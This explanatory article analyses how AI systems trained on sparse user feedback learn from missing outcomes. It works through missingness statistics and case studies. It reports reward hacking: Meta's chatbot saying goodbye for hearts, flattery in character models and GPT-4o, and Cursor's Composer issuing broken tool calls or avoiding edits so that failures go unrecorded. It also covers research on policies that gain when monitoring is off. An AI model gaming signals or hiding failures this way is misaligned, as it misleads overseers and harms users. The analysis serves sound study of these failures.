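# Training AI on real-world outcomes when most outcomes are never recorded

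## What training on outcomes involves, and the ways an outcome goes missing

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains an AI system by making actions more likely when good results followed them. Some results come from automatic tests, such as whether a program passes its checks. Others come from the world, such as whether a patient recovers or a code change stays in a project. Developers want results from the world because these are closer to what they care about, but in most cases nobody records what happened after the system acted.

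The gaps are large. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot give the "Love" reaction, a heart, to roughly one message in a thousand. Outcomes are recorded more often in medicine, but in some places most are still missing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), a study in a Kenyan clinic network, had patients' own reports for only about 38.5% of visits, because most patients did not answer the follow-up call eight days later.

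A small recorded share would be tolerable if it resembled the rest. Pollsters can use samples of far less than 0.6% of a population. Whether the recorded cases resemble the others depends on why some were recorded and others were not.

### How a recorded outcome changes a policy

Researchers call the system being trained a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is a reply. The chatbot can give different replies to the same question, and training changes how likely each one is.

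Training a policy on outcomes usually takes two stages, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe for language models in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. Developers first train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good a reply is. They then train the policy to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. They need the reward model because the policy generates many replies during training that no user will ever see, and something has to score them. The data behind those scores are themselves a stand-in for what people want. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls people's recorded preferences a "proxy signal", which developers use because nobody can write down a formula for what people want.

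Han and colleagues describe the steps at Meta. They chose the heart partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They then built a million training examples from real conversations. Each example held up to ten earlier turns, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label, which was 1 if the user had added a heart and 0 if not. The label 0 therefore covers replies that users liked without adding a heart, as well as replies they disliked. Hearts are so rare that the team oversampled them until they made up 10% of the data. They trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, on these examples to predict the probability of a heart.

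The policy was a larger model, with 70 billion parameters. It wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the selected reply was used to update the policy. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, and a penalty kept the policy from drifting far from its starting point. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline did, and its tone became "more positive and bubbly". The method therefore works in the sense that it moves the policy toward whatever the recorded signal rewards.

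A recorded outcome can also serve as the reward directly, with no predictor in between. A classic rule for this is REINFORCE, which Ronald J. Williams published in 1992. As O'Reilly's textbook chapter *REINFORCE* explains it, actions with good outcomes become more probable and actions with bad outcomes less so. After each case, the rule changes the policy's adjustable numbers by

step size × R × ∇ log π(a | x)

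Here R is the outcome, π(a | x) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation x, and the ∇ term is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest.

To illustrate the rule, suppose a policy chooses between two answers and has a single adjustable number θ, with the probability of the first answer equal to 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 that probability is 50%, and the ∇ term for the first answer is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the policy gives the first answer and the outcome is good, coded as R = 1, a step size of 0.1 raises θ to 0.05 and the probability to about 51.2%. A bad outcome, coded as R = −1, would instead lower the probability to about 48.8%. Training repeats this update many times, usually averaging over large batches of cases. Each case needs a value for R, so when the outcome is missing, the developer must either leave the case out or substitute some number.

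Some companies now run this loop on live traffic. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trains its coding model Composer on the behavior of its users, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from conversations with the current version and turns users' responses into reward signals. It then computes new weights, tests them for regressions and releases the result. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data nearly on-policy. Data is on-policy when it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Much of the mathematics of missing outcomes comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from data gathered under another.

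### Notation for a missing outcome

R is the outcome of a case, here usually 1 for good and 0 for bad. O is the observation indicator, which is 1 if someone recorded the outcome and 0 if not. The observation probability is the chance that O equals 1, and statisticians call it the propensity.

What this chance may depend on is a modeling choice with large consequences. Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, write it as p(o | x), so that it varies only with the situation x. They also require it to lie strictly between 0 and 1. The requirement that it be above 0, so that every kind of case has some chance of being recorded, is known as positivity. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, let the probability depend on the outcome as well. In the symbols used here,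 theirs is

e(x, a, r) = P(O = 1 | x, a, R = r)

Adding r allows for the possibility that getting worse makes a patient less likely to answer the phone, which p(o | x) rules out.

With some signals, developers do not know O. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user copying a chatbot's answer, which happens only if the user likes the answer (R = 1) and is also inclined to copy it (O = 1). The log records only the product, R × O, so a 0 can come from a dissatisfied user or from a satisfied one who had no use for a copy. Thumbs buttons are easier to work with because developers can see when a user gave no rating.

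### Listing every case by status

Before doing any statistical analysis, a developer can list every case in which the system acted and give each one a status. The list has to start from the log of actions, because the log of outcomes leaves out cases whose outcomes were never recorded.

Clinical researchers already do something like this in their trial reports, which normally include a diagram that accounts for every patient. A good model is the trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It tested a language-model assistant for clinicians in 16 clinics of the same Kenyan network that Korom and colleagues studied. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days of the visit.

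*Recorded* is the simple status. Research assistants phoned the trial's patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported problems. The main analysis included 9,347 patients, each classed as a failure or non-failure. In software, Cursor tracks whether Composer's edits persist in the user's codebase.

A patient on day 5 of the 14 is *still pending*. Nothing has gone wrong so far, but something still could by day 14. Statisticians call this censoring, meaning they know only that the event had not happened by the time observation stopped. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so an edit from ten minutes ago is pending too. Jackson and colleagues expect the wait to grow as the model takes on longer background tasks and users check in only every few hours. Takehi and colleagues note that in online shopping the wait can already last weeks.

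A case is *lost to follow-up* when the follow-up window closes with no answer. The trial lost 90 patients this way even though its staff called every day. The losses were uneven, with 61 among patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 29 among the rest. Together they were under 1% of those enrolled, whereas about 60% of outcomes were missing in the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, which relied on the clinics' routine calls. The daily calls probably explain much of the difference, although the trial also turned away people who were unwilling or unable to take follow-up calls. Something similar happens in software when a developer asks the assistant one question, reads the reply and leaves. About a third of the conversations that Nam and colleagues examined ended after a single prompt, so they contained no later message from which to judge the reply.

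Some outcomes are missing *because a decision prevented anyone from observing them*. In the trial, clinicians judged about half of the adults they assessed to be at risk of diabetes, but tested only 5.8% of these at-risk patients in the control group and 5.1% in the AI group. Nobody knows whether the others would have tested positive, and phoning them would not settle it. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. In software, part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, so when it asks the user a clarifying question and writes no code, there is no edit to judge. A later test could still show whether an untested patient has diabetes, but an edit that Composer never wrote has no outcome to recover.

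Finally, a case can be *removed by the data pipeline*, the rules and software that turn events into training data. The trial's staff could not match 13 patients to an electronic medical record. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command), but now counts them as failures.

Of the 10,591 patients in the trial who were eligible and gave consent, 9,347 appear in the main analysis. Staff lost contact with 90, and 11 withdrew. The other 1,143, over twelve times as many as staff lost contact with, are missing because record matching failed or the study's own rules excluded them. The most familiar source of missing data therefore need not be the largest. The exclusions were not necessarily wrong, since 570 of these patients had seen clinicians who had not agreed to take part. Each status applies to a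 particular outcome rather than to the patient as a whole, so someone with a recorded 14-day result may never have had a diabetes test.

### Three kinds of missingness

The statuses describe how an outcome went missing. Whether the remaining cases are misleading depends on how the probability of observing an outcome relates to the outcome itself. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missingness based on this relationship.

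Outcomes are *missing completely at random* when every case has the same chance of being recorded. This rarely happens by accident, but researchers can arrange it. Korom and colleagues drew 5,666 visits at random and had physicians grade the clinical notes. The other visits have no grade only because they weren't drawn, so the average grade in the sample is a fair estimate of the average for all visits, though less precise than if every visit had been graded.

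Outcomes are *missing at random*, a confusing name for a weaker condition, when their chance of being recorded depends only on things that were recorded. Suppose that users of a coding assistant rate its debugging answers more often than its explanations, but that within each type of request, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating. A plain average then gives debugging too much weight. The developer knows the type of every request, rated or not, so they can correct this by averaging the ratings within each type and weighting each average by that type's share of all traffic. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) states this condition for chatbot feedback, with topics in place of request types, and calls it a strong assumption.

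In the third kind, *missing not at random*, the chance of being recorded depends on the outcome itself, even after allowing for everything recorded. Wei and colleagues give the example of chronically ill patients who skip a quality-of-life questionnaire because their symptoms have worsened. In their marketing example, good outcomes go missing instead. An expensive purchase often begins on a phone and ends on a desktop computer, which breaks the link between the advertisement and the sale, while the log correctly records people who buy nothing. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied chatbot users are more likely to leave feedback than satisfied ones. In the Google logs, about 7% of turns carried negative sentiment and 1% positive, which fits this assumption but doesn't prove it, because users have to complain to get a fix and gain nothing by saying thanks.

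So the bad outcomes vanish in one setting and the good ones in another. No general rule about what silence means will cover both.

Collecting more of the same data does not help with this third kind. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients answer a follow-up message, and 400 of them say they recovered. If the silent patients did equally well, 800 of the 1,000 recovered. If only 200 of the silent patients recovered, the total is 600, and two in three recovered patients answered, compared with one in four of the others. Both cases produce the same replies. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the kind collected would not determine the recovery rate.

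The developer wants E[R | x, a], the average outcome of an action in a given situation. The records supply E[R | x, a, O = 1], the average among recorded cases. A larger sample reduces the random error in estimating the second average, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the two. Wei and colleagues, in slides that accompany their paper, warn that "more data can estimate the wrong conditional mean very precisely." The records alone usually don't show which kind of missingness is present, because a developer would need the missing outcomes to check whether missingness depends on them. The developer therefore needs something beyond the records, such as a further measurement, an assumption about whose outcomes go missing, or an effort to trace some of the missing cases.

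### The advice example

In an invented example with all of these features, a health assistant answers patients' questions in one of two styles, A or B. It uses each style in 1,000 cases, with similar patients in both groups. The developer later messages every patient to ask whether they have recovered. Patients who never reply are lost to follow-up.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
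| Patients who recover | 70% | 60% |
| Share of recovered patients who reply | 20% | 40% |
| Share of other patients who reply | 40% | 10% |

R is 1 if a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Under style A, the probability of observing the outcome is 0.2 when R = 1 and 0.4 when R = 0. Under style B, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. The outcomes are therefore missing not at random, and the pattern differs between the styles, since recovered patients' outcomes are less likely to be observed than other patients' under A and more likely under B.

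Style A leads to 700 recoveries and style B to 600, so style A is better. The developer doesn't know this because they see only the replies.

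## What a reward model learns when silence is dropped or scored

The simplest ways for the developer of the health assistant to handle patients who never replied are to drop them, count each one as a failure, or count each one as a success. In the advice example, all three methods rank the worse style first.

Under style A, 140 of the 700 patients who recovered reply, as do 120 of the 300 who did not. Under style B, 240 of the 600 who recovered reply, as do 40 of the 400 who did not. These replies give the following apparent recovery rates:

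| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| True recovery rate | 70% | 60% |
| Silent patients dropped | 53.8% | 85.7% |
| Silence counted as failure | 14% | 24% |
| Silence counted as success | 88% | 96% |

Dropping the silent patients leaves 260 replies for A, 140 of which report a recovery, and 280 for B, 240 of which do. If silence counts as failure, the same 140 and 240 recoveries are divided by all 1,000 cases. If silence counts as success, only the reported failures count against a style, 120 for A and 40 for B.

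A reward model fitted to any of these versions of the data will score B above A, and training will then move the policy toward B. If the policy ends up using B for everyone, the recovery rate falls from 65%, the average of the two styles, to 60%, but every number the developer can see improves. The share of replies that report recovery rises from 70% to 86%, reported recoveries rise from 190 to 240 per thousand patients, and reported failures fall from 80 to 40.

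Using the outcomes directly as rewards, without a reward model, does not avoid the problem. REINFORCE multiplies each update by R, so a case with R = 0 changes nothing, just like a dropped case. If the developer codes bad outcomes as 0, dropping silence and counting it as failure have the same effect. If the developer codes them as −1, dropping a case treats it as halfway between good and bad. The average reward per case is then 0.02 for A (140 good outcomes minus 120 bad ones, divided by 1,000) and 0.20 for B, so the policy still moves the wrong way, toward B.

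### The bias from dropping silence

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. For a given response in a given situation, let p be the true probability of a good outcome. Let q1 be the chance that the outcome is on record if it is good, and q0 the same chance if it is bad. In the earlier notation, q1 is e(x, a, 1) and q0 is e(x, a, 0). Over many such cases, a share p × q1 become recorded successes and a share (1 − p) × q0 become recorded failures. Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds of success among the recorded cases, and taking the logarithm gives

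log-odds among recorded cases = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(q1 / q0)

The first term on the right is the true log-odds of success, which the developer wants. The second term depends only on who replies. A reward model for a yes-or-no outcome usually computes a score on the log-odds scale before converting it to a probability, so selective replies add the second term to each response's score.

For style A, the true log-odds are 0.85 and the reply term is log(0.2/0.4), or −0.69, for a total of 0.15. For style B, the true log-odds are 0.41 and the reply term is log(0.4/0.1), or 1.39, for a total of 1.79. A's true advantage is 0.44, but the reply terms favor B by 2.08, almost five times as much.

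Statisticians use the same formula in a setting where it does no harm. *Local Case-Control Sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) considers data sets so large that an analyst wants to fit a model to only part of the data. The analyst keeps most of the rare outcomes and a small share of the common ones, fits the model, and then subtracts log(q1/q0). The paper notes that the formula also holds when the ratio varies from case to case. The analyst can make this correction because they chose the probabilities, whereas a developer who collects feedback did not choose them and cannot work them out from the replies alone.

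Some selection is harmless even without a correction. If satisfied users are five times as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones, whatever the response, every score rises by log 5 and the ranking stays the same. The ratio can also differ between situations. If people who ask about debugging complain more readily than people who ask for explanations, the scores of all candidate answers to a debugging question shift equally, so comparisons between those answers are still sound.

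The ratio becomes a problem when it depends on the response, because log(q1/q0) then acts as a bonus for responses that get satisfied people to answer and leave dissatisfied people silent. For instance, if the health assistant ends its advice with "write to me when you feel better", it will probably hear from more of the patients who recover, which raises its score without changing anyone's health.

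Fithian and Hastie also show that a constant ratio is safe only if the model is flexible enough to fit the truth. In their invented example, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for the 10% of people with a family history of it, and lowers the risk for everyone else. The analyst's model is too simple to capture this because it assumes oatmeal has the same effect on everyone. It estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4 when the model is fitted to the whole population, but cuts the odds by 56% when the model is fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Reward models built from language models are far more flexible than this regression, so they are probably less prone to such reversals, but no reward model fits perfectly.

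*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) gives an idea of how large the bias can get in a real feedback system. The study examined 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins, after which buyers and sellers could rate each other. Buyers left a rating in 68% of the auctions, and 99% of their ratings were positive. Dellarocas and Wood then estimated how many buyers were actually satisfied, based on how often one side, both sides or neither side left a rating, and who went first. In their most detailed model, 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied.

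If the buyers who left ratings were honest, these figures imply that about 85% of satisfied buyers left a rating, compared with about 3% of dissatisfied buyers. The 78.9% estimate comes from a model, and nobody surveyed the silent buyers to check it. If it is roughly right, dropping the silent cases overstated satisfaction by 20 percentage points, even though two-thirds of buyers left ratings, a far higher share than any chatbot gets.

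The eBay data also include a ratio that depends on the rated trader's behavior. When one trader posted a favorable rating first, the other became more likely to return one if satisfied and to stay silent if mildly dissatisfied. A seller could therefore raise q1 and lower q0 by rating buyers favorably first, without shipping better coins.

### Counting silence as failure or success

If silence is instead scored as failure, only recorded successes get the label 1, so the model predicts p × q1, the chance that the outcome is good and somebody records it. Whether dissatisfied users complain doesn't affect this prediction, because a complaint and silence get the same label.

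Machine-learning researchers call this kind of data positive and unlabeled, because it contains some confirmed positive cases and many others that could be positive or negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the methods for it. If q1 is the same for every case, the model's ranking is correct, and dividing its predictions by q1 recovers p. The ranking is also correct if q1 rises with p, as when people are more likely to click on an advertisement the more it interests them. Neither condition holds if q1 varies for reasons unrelated to p. Bekker and Davis mention that clicks on an advertisement depend on its position on the page, and that whether a sick person sees a doctor depends partly on their socioeconomic status. Wang and colleagues point out that many of the standard methods assume q1 doesn't vary in this second way, and they propose a corrected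 reward model for chatbot signals.

If silence counts as success, the model learns 1 − (1 − p) × q0, the chance that nobody records a failure, where p is the chance of success and q0 is the chance that a failure is recorded. An analyst does roughly the same thing by treating every patient without a diabetes diagnosis as free of diabetes, although many cases go undiagnosed. A response can then earn a high score by causing fewer failures or by making failures less likely to be recorded.

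Dropping silence preserves the ranking if q1/q0 is the same for every response. Scoring silence as failure preserves it if q1 is the same for every response, and scoring silence as success preserves it if q0 is. None of these conditions holds in the advice example, where q1 doubles from A to B, q0 falls to a quarter of its value, and q1/q0 therefore rises eightfold.

A developer who knows how outcomes are recorded can sometimes make a sensible choice between dropping silence and scoring it. If an application automatically sends a report whenever it crashes, q0 for crashes is close to 1 and counting silence as "no crash" is accurate, but most user feedback is not recorded this reliably.

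### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues counted silence as failure when they trained a Meta chatbot on hearts, which only about one message in a thousand received. The reward model therefore learned p × q1, with a very small q1. If users were pleased with even half of the replies, only about one pleased user in 500 added a heart. With numbers like these, q1 has much more room to move than p. A reply that pleases everyone instead of half of all users would double its score, but a reply that made pleased users ten times as likely to tap the heart would multiply its score by ten. (The team's oversampling of hearts to 10% of the training data is harmless in this respect. It multiplies the odds by about 111 for every reply alike, so it does not affect the ranking.)

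Users seldom add a heart when a chatbot declines a request, even if declining was right, so valid refusals were labeled 0 and the reward model learned to penalize some of them. The team tried filtering these examples out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they kept the examples and relied on a separate safety reward to offset the penalty. In their tests, the rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% in the baseline to 12.8% and 12.7% in the two versions trained on hearts.

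The farewells are a clearer case. The team found that users often gave a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. People who say goodbye politely may have had a good conversation, and the end may be when a satisfied user has a moment to react. Neither explanation implies that "bye" made the conversation better, but because the reward model scored individual replies, it credited the farewell.

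The policy then said goodbye more often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the version with a moderate weight on hearts and 2.8% in the one with the heaviest weight. Phrases like "sending love" also became common in the heaviest-weight version. Both versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. In one sample, the assistant answers a user's greeting with a goodbye. In another, a user types gibberish and the assistant says goodbye again at every turn. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, the usual term for a policy scoring well on the reward in a way its developers did not intend.

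The live test compared the three versions on at least a million prompts each, with users assigned at random. Hearts rose 28%, from about 1,000 to about 1,280 per million replies. Because of the random assignment, the training almost certainly caused the increase. What the increase means is much less certain, because the test measured the same selective signal that the reward model had learned from. Hearts go up if more users are satisfied, but also if the same number are satisfied and more of them tap the heart. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the more than 998,000 replies per million that received no heart don't help.

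The same goes for the checks on the reward model. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, which is good evidence that it predicts hearts. But the team found it poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably only useful for improving tone and style.

Hearts have some value as a signal, since the link between first-day hearts and second-week activity held even after the team controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. But this correlation was measured when no policy was being trained to collect hearts, and a heart for a well-timed goodbye may not predict later activity as well. The paper suggests that such tricks could reduce long-term engagement, and it gives no retention figures from the live test. A separate reward model, trained on annotators'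 judgments of helpfulness, scored both heart-trained versions lower, by about 4% at the moderate weight and 16% at the heaviest. So the moderate version, which gained 9.7% more hearts, looks more defensible.

### A second attempt with chat characters

Another team at Meta tried a wider set of signals and ended up trusting them less. As Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report, the company trained 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a preference model, which learned from annotators who compared pairs of replies. Alongside it, the team trained models to predict five things users might do after a reply:

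- continue the conversation within ten minutes
- react with a heart
- react with a thumbs up
- react with a thumbs down
- write explicit feedback

For most of these signals, the label was 1 if the user took the action and 0 if not. A user's silence therefore counted against the reply in the heart data and in its favor in the thumbs-down data.

The team found several biases, and in the first two, q1 depends on the response. Users often gave no thumbs up to an early clarifying question, even a useful one, and saved their reaction for the concrete answer that came later. The thumbs model therefore scored long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learned to score flattery highly. This is close to what Han and colleagues saw with hearts in a different product.

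The other two biases concern the conversation around the reply. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict the label fairly well from the type of conversation, without judging the reply. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

Nie and colleagues stopped using these models as direct rewards, a decision they link to the failure of their twelfth version, V12. Before releasing a version, they calculated its win rate, meaning how often a reward model preferred its replies to those of the previous version. V12 had a win rate of 70.7% on user traffic, the highest of any version, but only 43.7% on internal traffic from staff and contractors. In the live test, it barely changed how regularly people used the product, and it reduced the amount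 of use among active users by 2.9%. The team believes training had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably.

This is weaker evidence about missing feedback than it first appears. The win rates came from the preference models, which learned from annotators' comparisons. V12 shows that a policy can overfit a reward model, which could happen even if every user left a rating. The team's new rule of thumb, to keep win rates below 65%, also has little support. V12 is more unusual for the gap between its two win rates than for how high they were. The team also reports a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic for V14, which was one of the most successful versions, with 8.8% more regular use and 11.2% more use among active users.

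The live tests were better than a count of reactions because Meta can log whether each user in the test came back. But one of the two main measures has a selection problem. It averages the amount of use only over people who used the product at all during the week, so a version that drove away its lightest users would look better. The team also reports the share of days with any use, which would reveal such a loss.

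After V12, the team kept two of the five signals, continuing the conversation and the thumbs up, but used them only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies. The top-ranked reply became a training example if it scored high enough. Ranking removes part of the bias because all the candidates answer the same prompt, so anything that depends only on the conversation so far, such as its topic or the user's mood, affects their scores equally. Ranking doesn't remove the preference for farewells and long answers, because that depends on the reply.

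Ranking alone is not much protection either, since Han and colleagues also chose the best of four candidates and still got the farewells. The more important difference is probably that annotators' preferences carried the most weight in the later system, whereas in the earlier one the heart model picked the winner on its own set of prompts. Nie and colleagues describe how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open question.

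### Missing ratings and flattery in the GPT-4o update

Ratings can mislead even when every user gives one, and this may explain the best-known failure of training on user feedback better than missing data does. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

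In its longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It also says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

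The tests before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to favorable metrics from a live test with a small number of users. Those metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. As at Meta, the test therefore relied partly on the same kind of signal used in training.

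OpenAI's account does not include how many users left ratings or how they differed from the rest, so it does not support blaming the episode on the small minority of users who rate replies. Thumbs ratings could have rewarded flattery in two ways. People who enjoy flattery might be more likely to leave ratings, so that the ratings overstate how popular it is. Or people in general might rate flattering replies more highly, in which case ratings from every user would show the same preference.

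An experiment can isolate the second possibility by asking everyone for a rating. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, using two studies with 1,604 participants in total. Participants in one study read a reply to an invented personal conflict, and those in the other discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some of them got a sycophantic model, which endorsed the user's actions, and others got one that did not. In both studies, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality.

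Selective replies cannot explain that difference, because the researchers asked all participants for ratings. Flattery alone can therefore bias the ratings. The same participants were also left worse off in ways the quality rating didn't measure. In the study with real conflicts, those who talked to the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to try to repair the relationship.

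Missing ratings may still have contributed to the problem at OpenAI, since the two effects can add up. Suppose that 60% of all users would approve of a plain reply if asked, and 65% would approve of a flattering one. Suppose also that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate the plain reply, but satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate the flattering one. Among the ratings received, approval is then 60% for the plain reply and 79% for the flattering one. Of that 19-point gap, 5 points reflect users' actual preferences and 14 come from differences in who submits a rating. Real figures like these would show how much of the problem a developer could fix by correcting for missing ratings. OpenAI has not published them, so the split for GPT-4o is unknown.

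Even a perfect correction would only recover the ratings that silent users would have given. It removes log(q1/q0) from the formula and leaves p, the probability of a good rating, which can differ from the probability that the user was well served. Nam and colleagues make a similar point about coding assistants, where a developer may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong.

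Timing is part of the difference. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI said its main error was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, contains examples of what short-term feedback misses. Users who asked the model to write their personal messages often accepted the drafts with words like "perfect". In a group of about 50 cases, users had sent such messages to partners, relatives or people they were attracted to, and many soon said they regretted it. A thumbs up given when the draft appeared would have recorded each of these cases as a success. They were a very small share of all conversations.

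## How training can make bad outcomes disappear from the data

Unlike a fixed set of logs, the data from a policy in training can change with each update, because the update changes what the policy does and its actions affect which outcomes get recorded. In the advice example, moving patients from style A to style B changes both the medical advice they receive and which of them reply. When a developer trains on those replies, the recorded score can rise because more patients recover or because fewer failures are recorded.

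Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study a formal version of this situation. In their model, the environment produces a reward for every action, and a separate "monitor" either reveals that reward or returns a blank. The policy's actions can affect the monitor. In one example, a human supervisor leaves and the rewards stop arriving, but the task is the same and the supervisor would still judge the work as before. The goal is therefore to maximize all the rewards, including unobserved ones. An earlier paper on the same model, *Beyond Optimism* (2024), gives an example in which pressing a button turns monitoring on, with a penalty. The best policy collects its reward with monitoring off, since an unseen reward still counts. If a developer trains only on recorded outcomes, however, unrecorded failures do not count against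 the policy.

### Broken tool calls and missing edits at Cursor

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Cursor's training of Composer on live use in which training made bad outcomes disappear from the data. In the first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts invalid tool calls as failures.

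In the second case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because a question leaves no edit to penalize. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a prompt is ambiguous, but the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, because of what the company calls a quirk in the reward function, and editing rates fell. Staff noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the rate. Cursor hasn't published either version of the function, so outsiders can't tell what the quirk was.

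Cursor reports good results from a live test of Composer 1.5. Edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't include the number of users or a margin of error. The first two measures could also improve without Composer getting better. If Cursor calculates persistence only among edits that Composer made, a version that avoids risky edits will score higher. A user who gives up and closes the program also sends no dissatisfied message. Latency doesn't have this problem, but it measures speed rather than quality. The persistence figure would be much easier to interpret if the post included how often each version made edits.

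Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted trick becomes a kind of "bug report" for the training system. This is plausible when users' reactions reach the developer, but sometimes they don't. Users who got a broken tool call probably noticed the problem, but Cursor's pipeline discarded the example, along with any reaction to it. Staff noticed the falling editing rate because they were tracking it, and the post mentions no complaints. A trick that makes dissatisfied users leave quietly would be even harder to catch. Users can also reward a trick, as they did when they gave Meta's chatbot hearts for its sign-offs.

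### Why training favors a discarded action

The arithmetic of the training update is enough to produce Composer's broken-call trick without any planning, although Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick, which suggests planning.

Suppose a policy chooses between several actions on a task. Each action a has an adjustable number θ_a, called its logit, and the policy takes the action with probability

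π(a) = e^(θ_a) / Σ_b e^(θ_b)

When developers train a softmax policy with REINFORCE, they usually subtract a reference value b, called the baseline, from each reward so that only better-than-usual results make an action more likely. When the policy takes action k and receives reward r(k), the update is proportional to (r(k) − b) × ∇ log π(k). For any other action d, the component of ∇ log π(k) for d's logit is −π(d), because raising d's logit takes probability away from k.

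If the pipeline discards every example of action d, then d never produces an update of its own. Its logit moves only when the policy takes some other action. Averaged over those actions, and with a step size of 1, the change is

Δθ_d = −π(d) × Σ π(k) × (r(k) − b)

where the sum runs over the retained actions. If their average reward is below the baseline, the sum is negative and the discarded action's logit rises. If their average is above the baseline, the logit falls. With one baseline for all tasks, training therefore shifts the policy toward the broken call on the tasks it tends to fail, and away from it on the tasks it tends to pass.

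If the baseline is the task's average retained reward, the sum is zero and the logit doesn't change, though the action's probability can still shift slightly as other logits change. When nothing is discarded, the baseline has no effect on the expected change, which is π(d) × (r(d) − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward over all actions on the task. Developers normally choose a baseline to reduce noise, and it affects the direction of training only when some of the data is missing.

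To see the size of the effect, suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy. A genuine attempt succeeds on 20% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones, and the policy starts by issuing a broken call 10% of the time on both. Success counts as 1, failure as 0, and the baseline is 0.5, the average among recorded attempts. In the first update, the broken call's logit on hard tasks changes by −0.1 × 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.5), or +0.027. On easy tasks it changes by −0.027. The effect feeds on itself, since a more common broken call has a larger π(d). Repeating the average update 23 times with the same baseline gives these results:

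| | At the start | After 23 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Broken calls on hard tasks | 10% | 51% |
| Broken calls on easy tasks | 10% | 4.5% |
| Success rate among recorded cases | 50% | 60% |
| Success rate among all cases | 45% | 43% |

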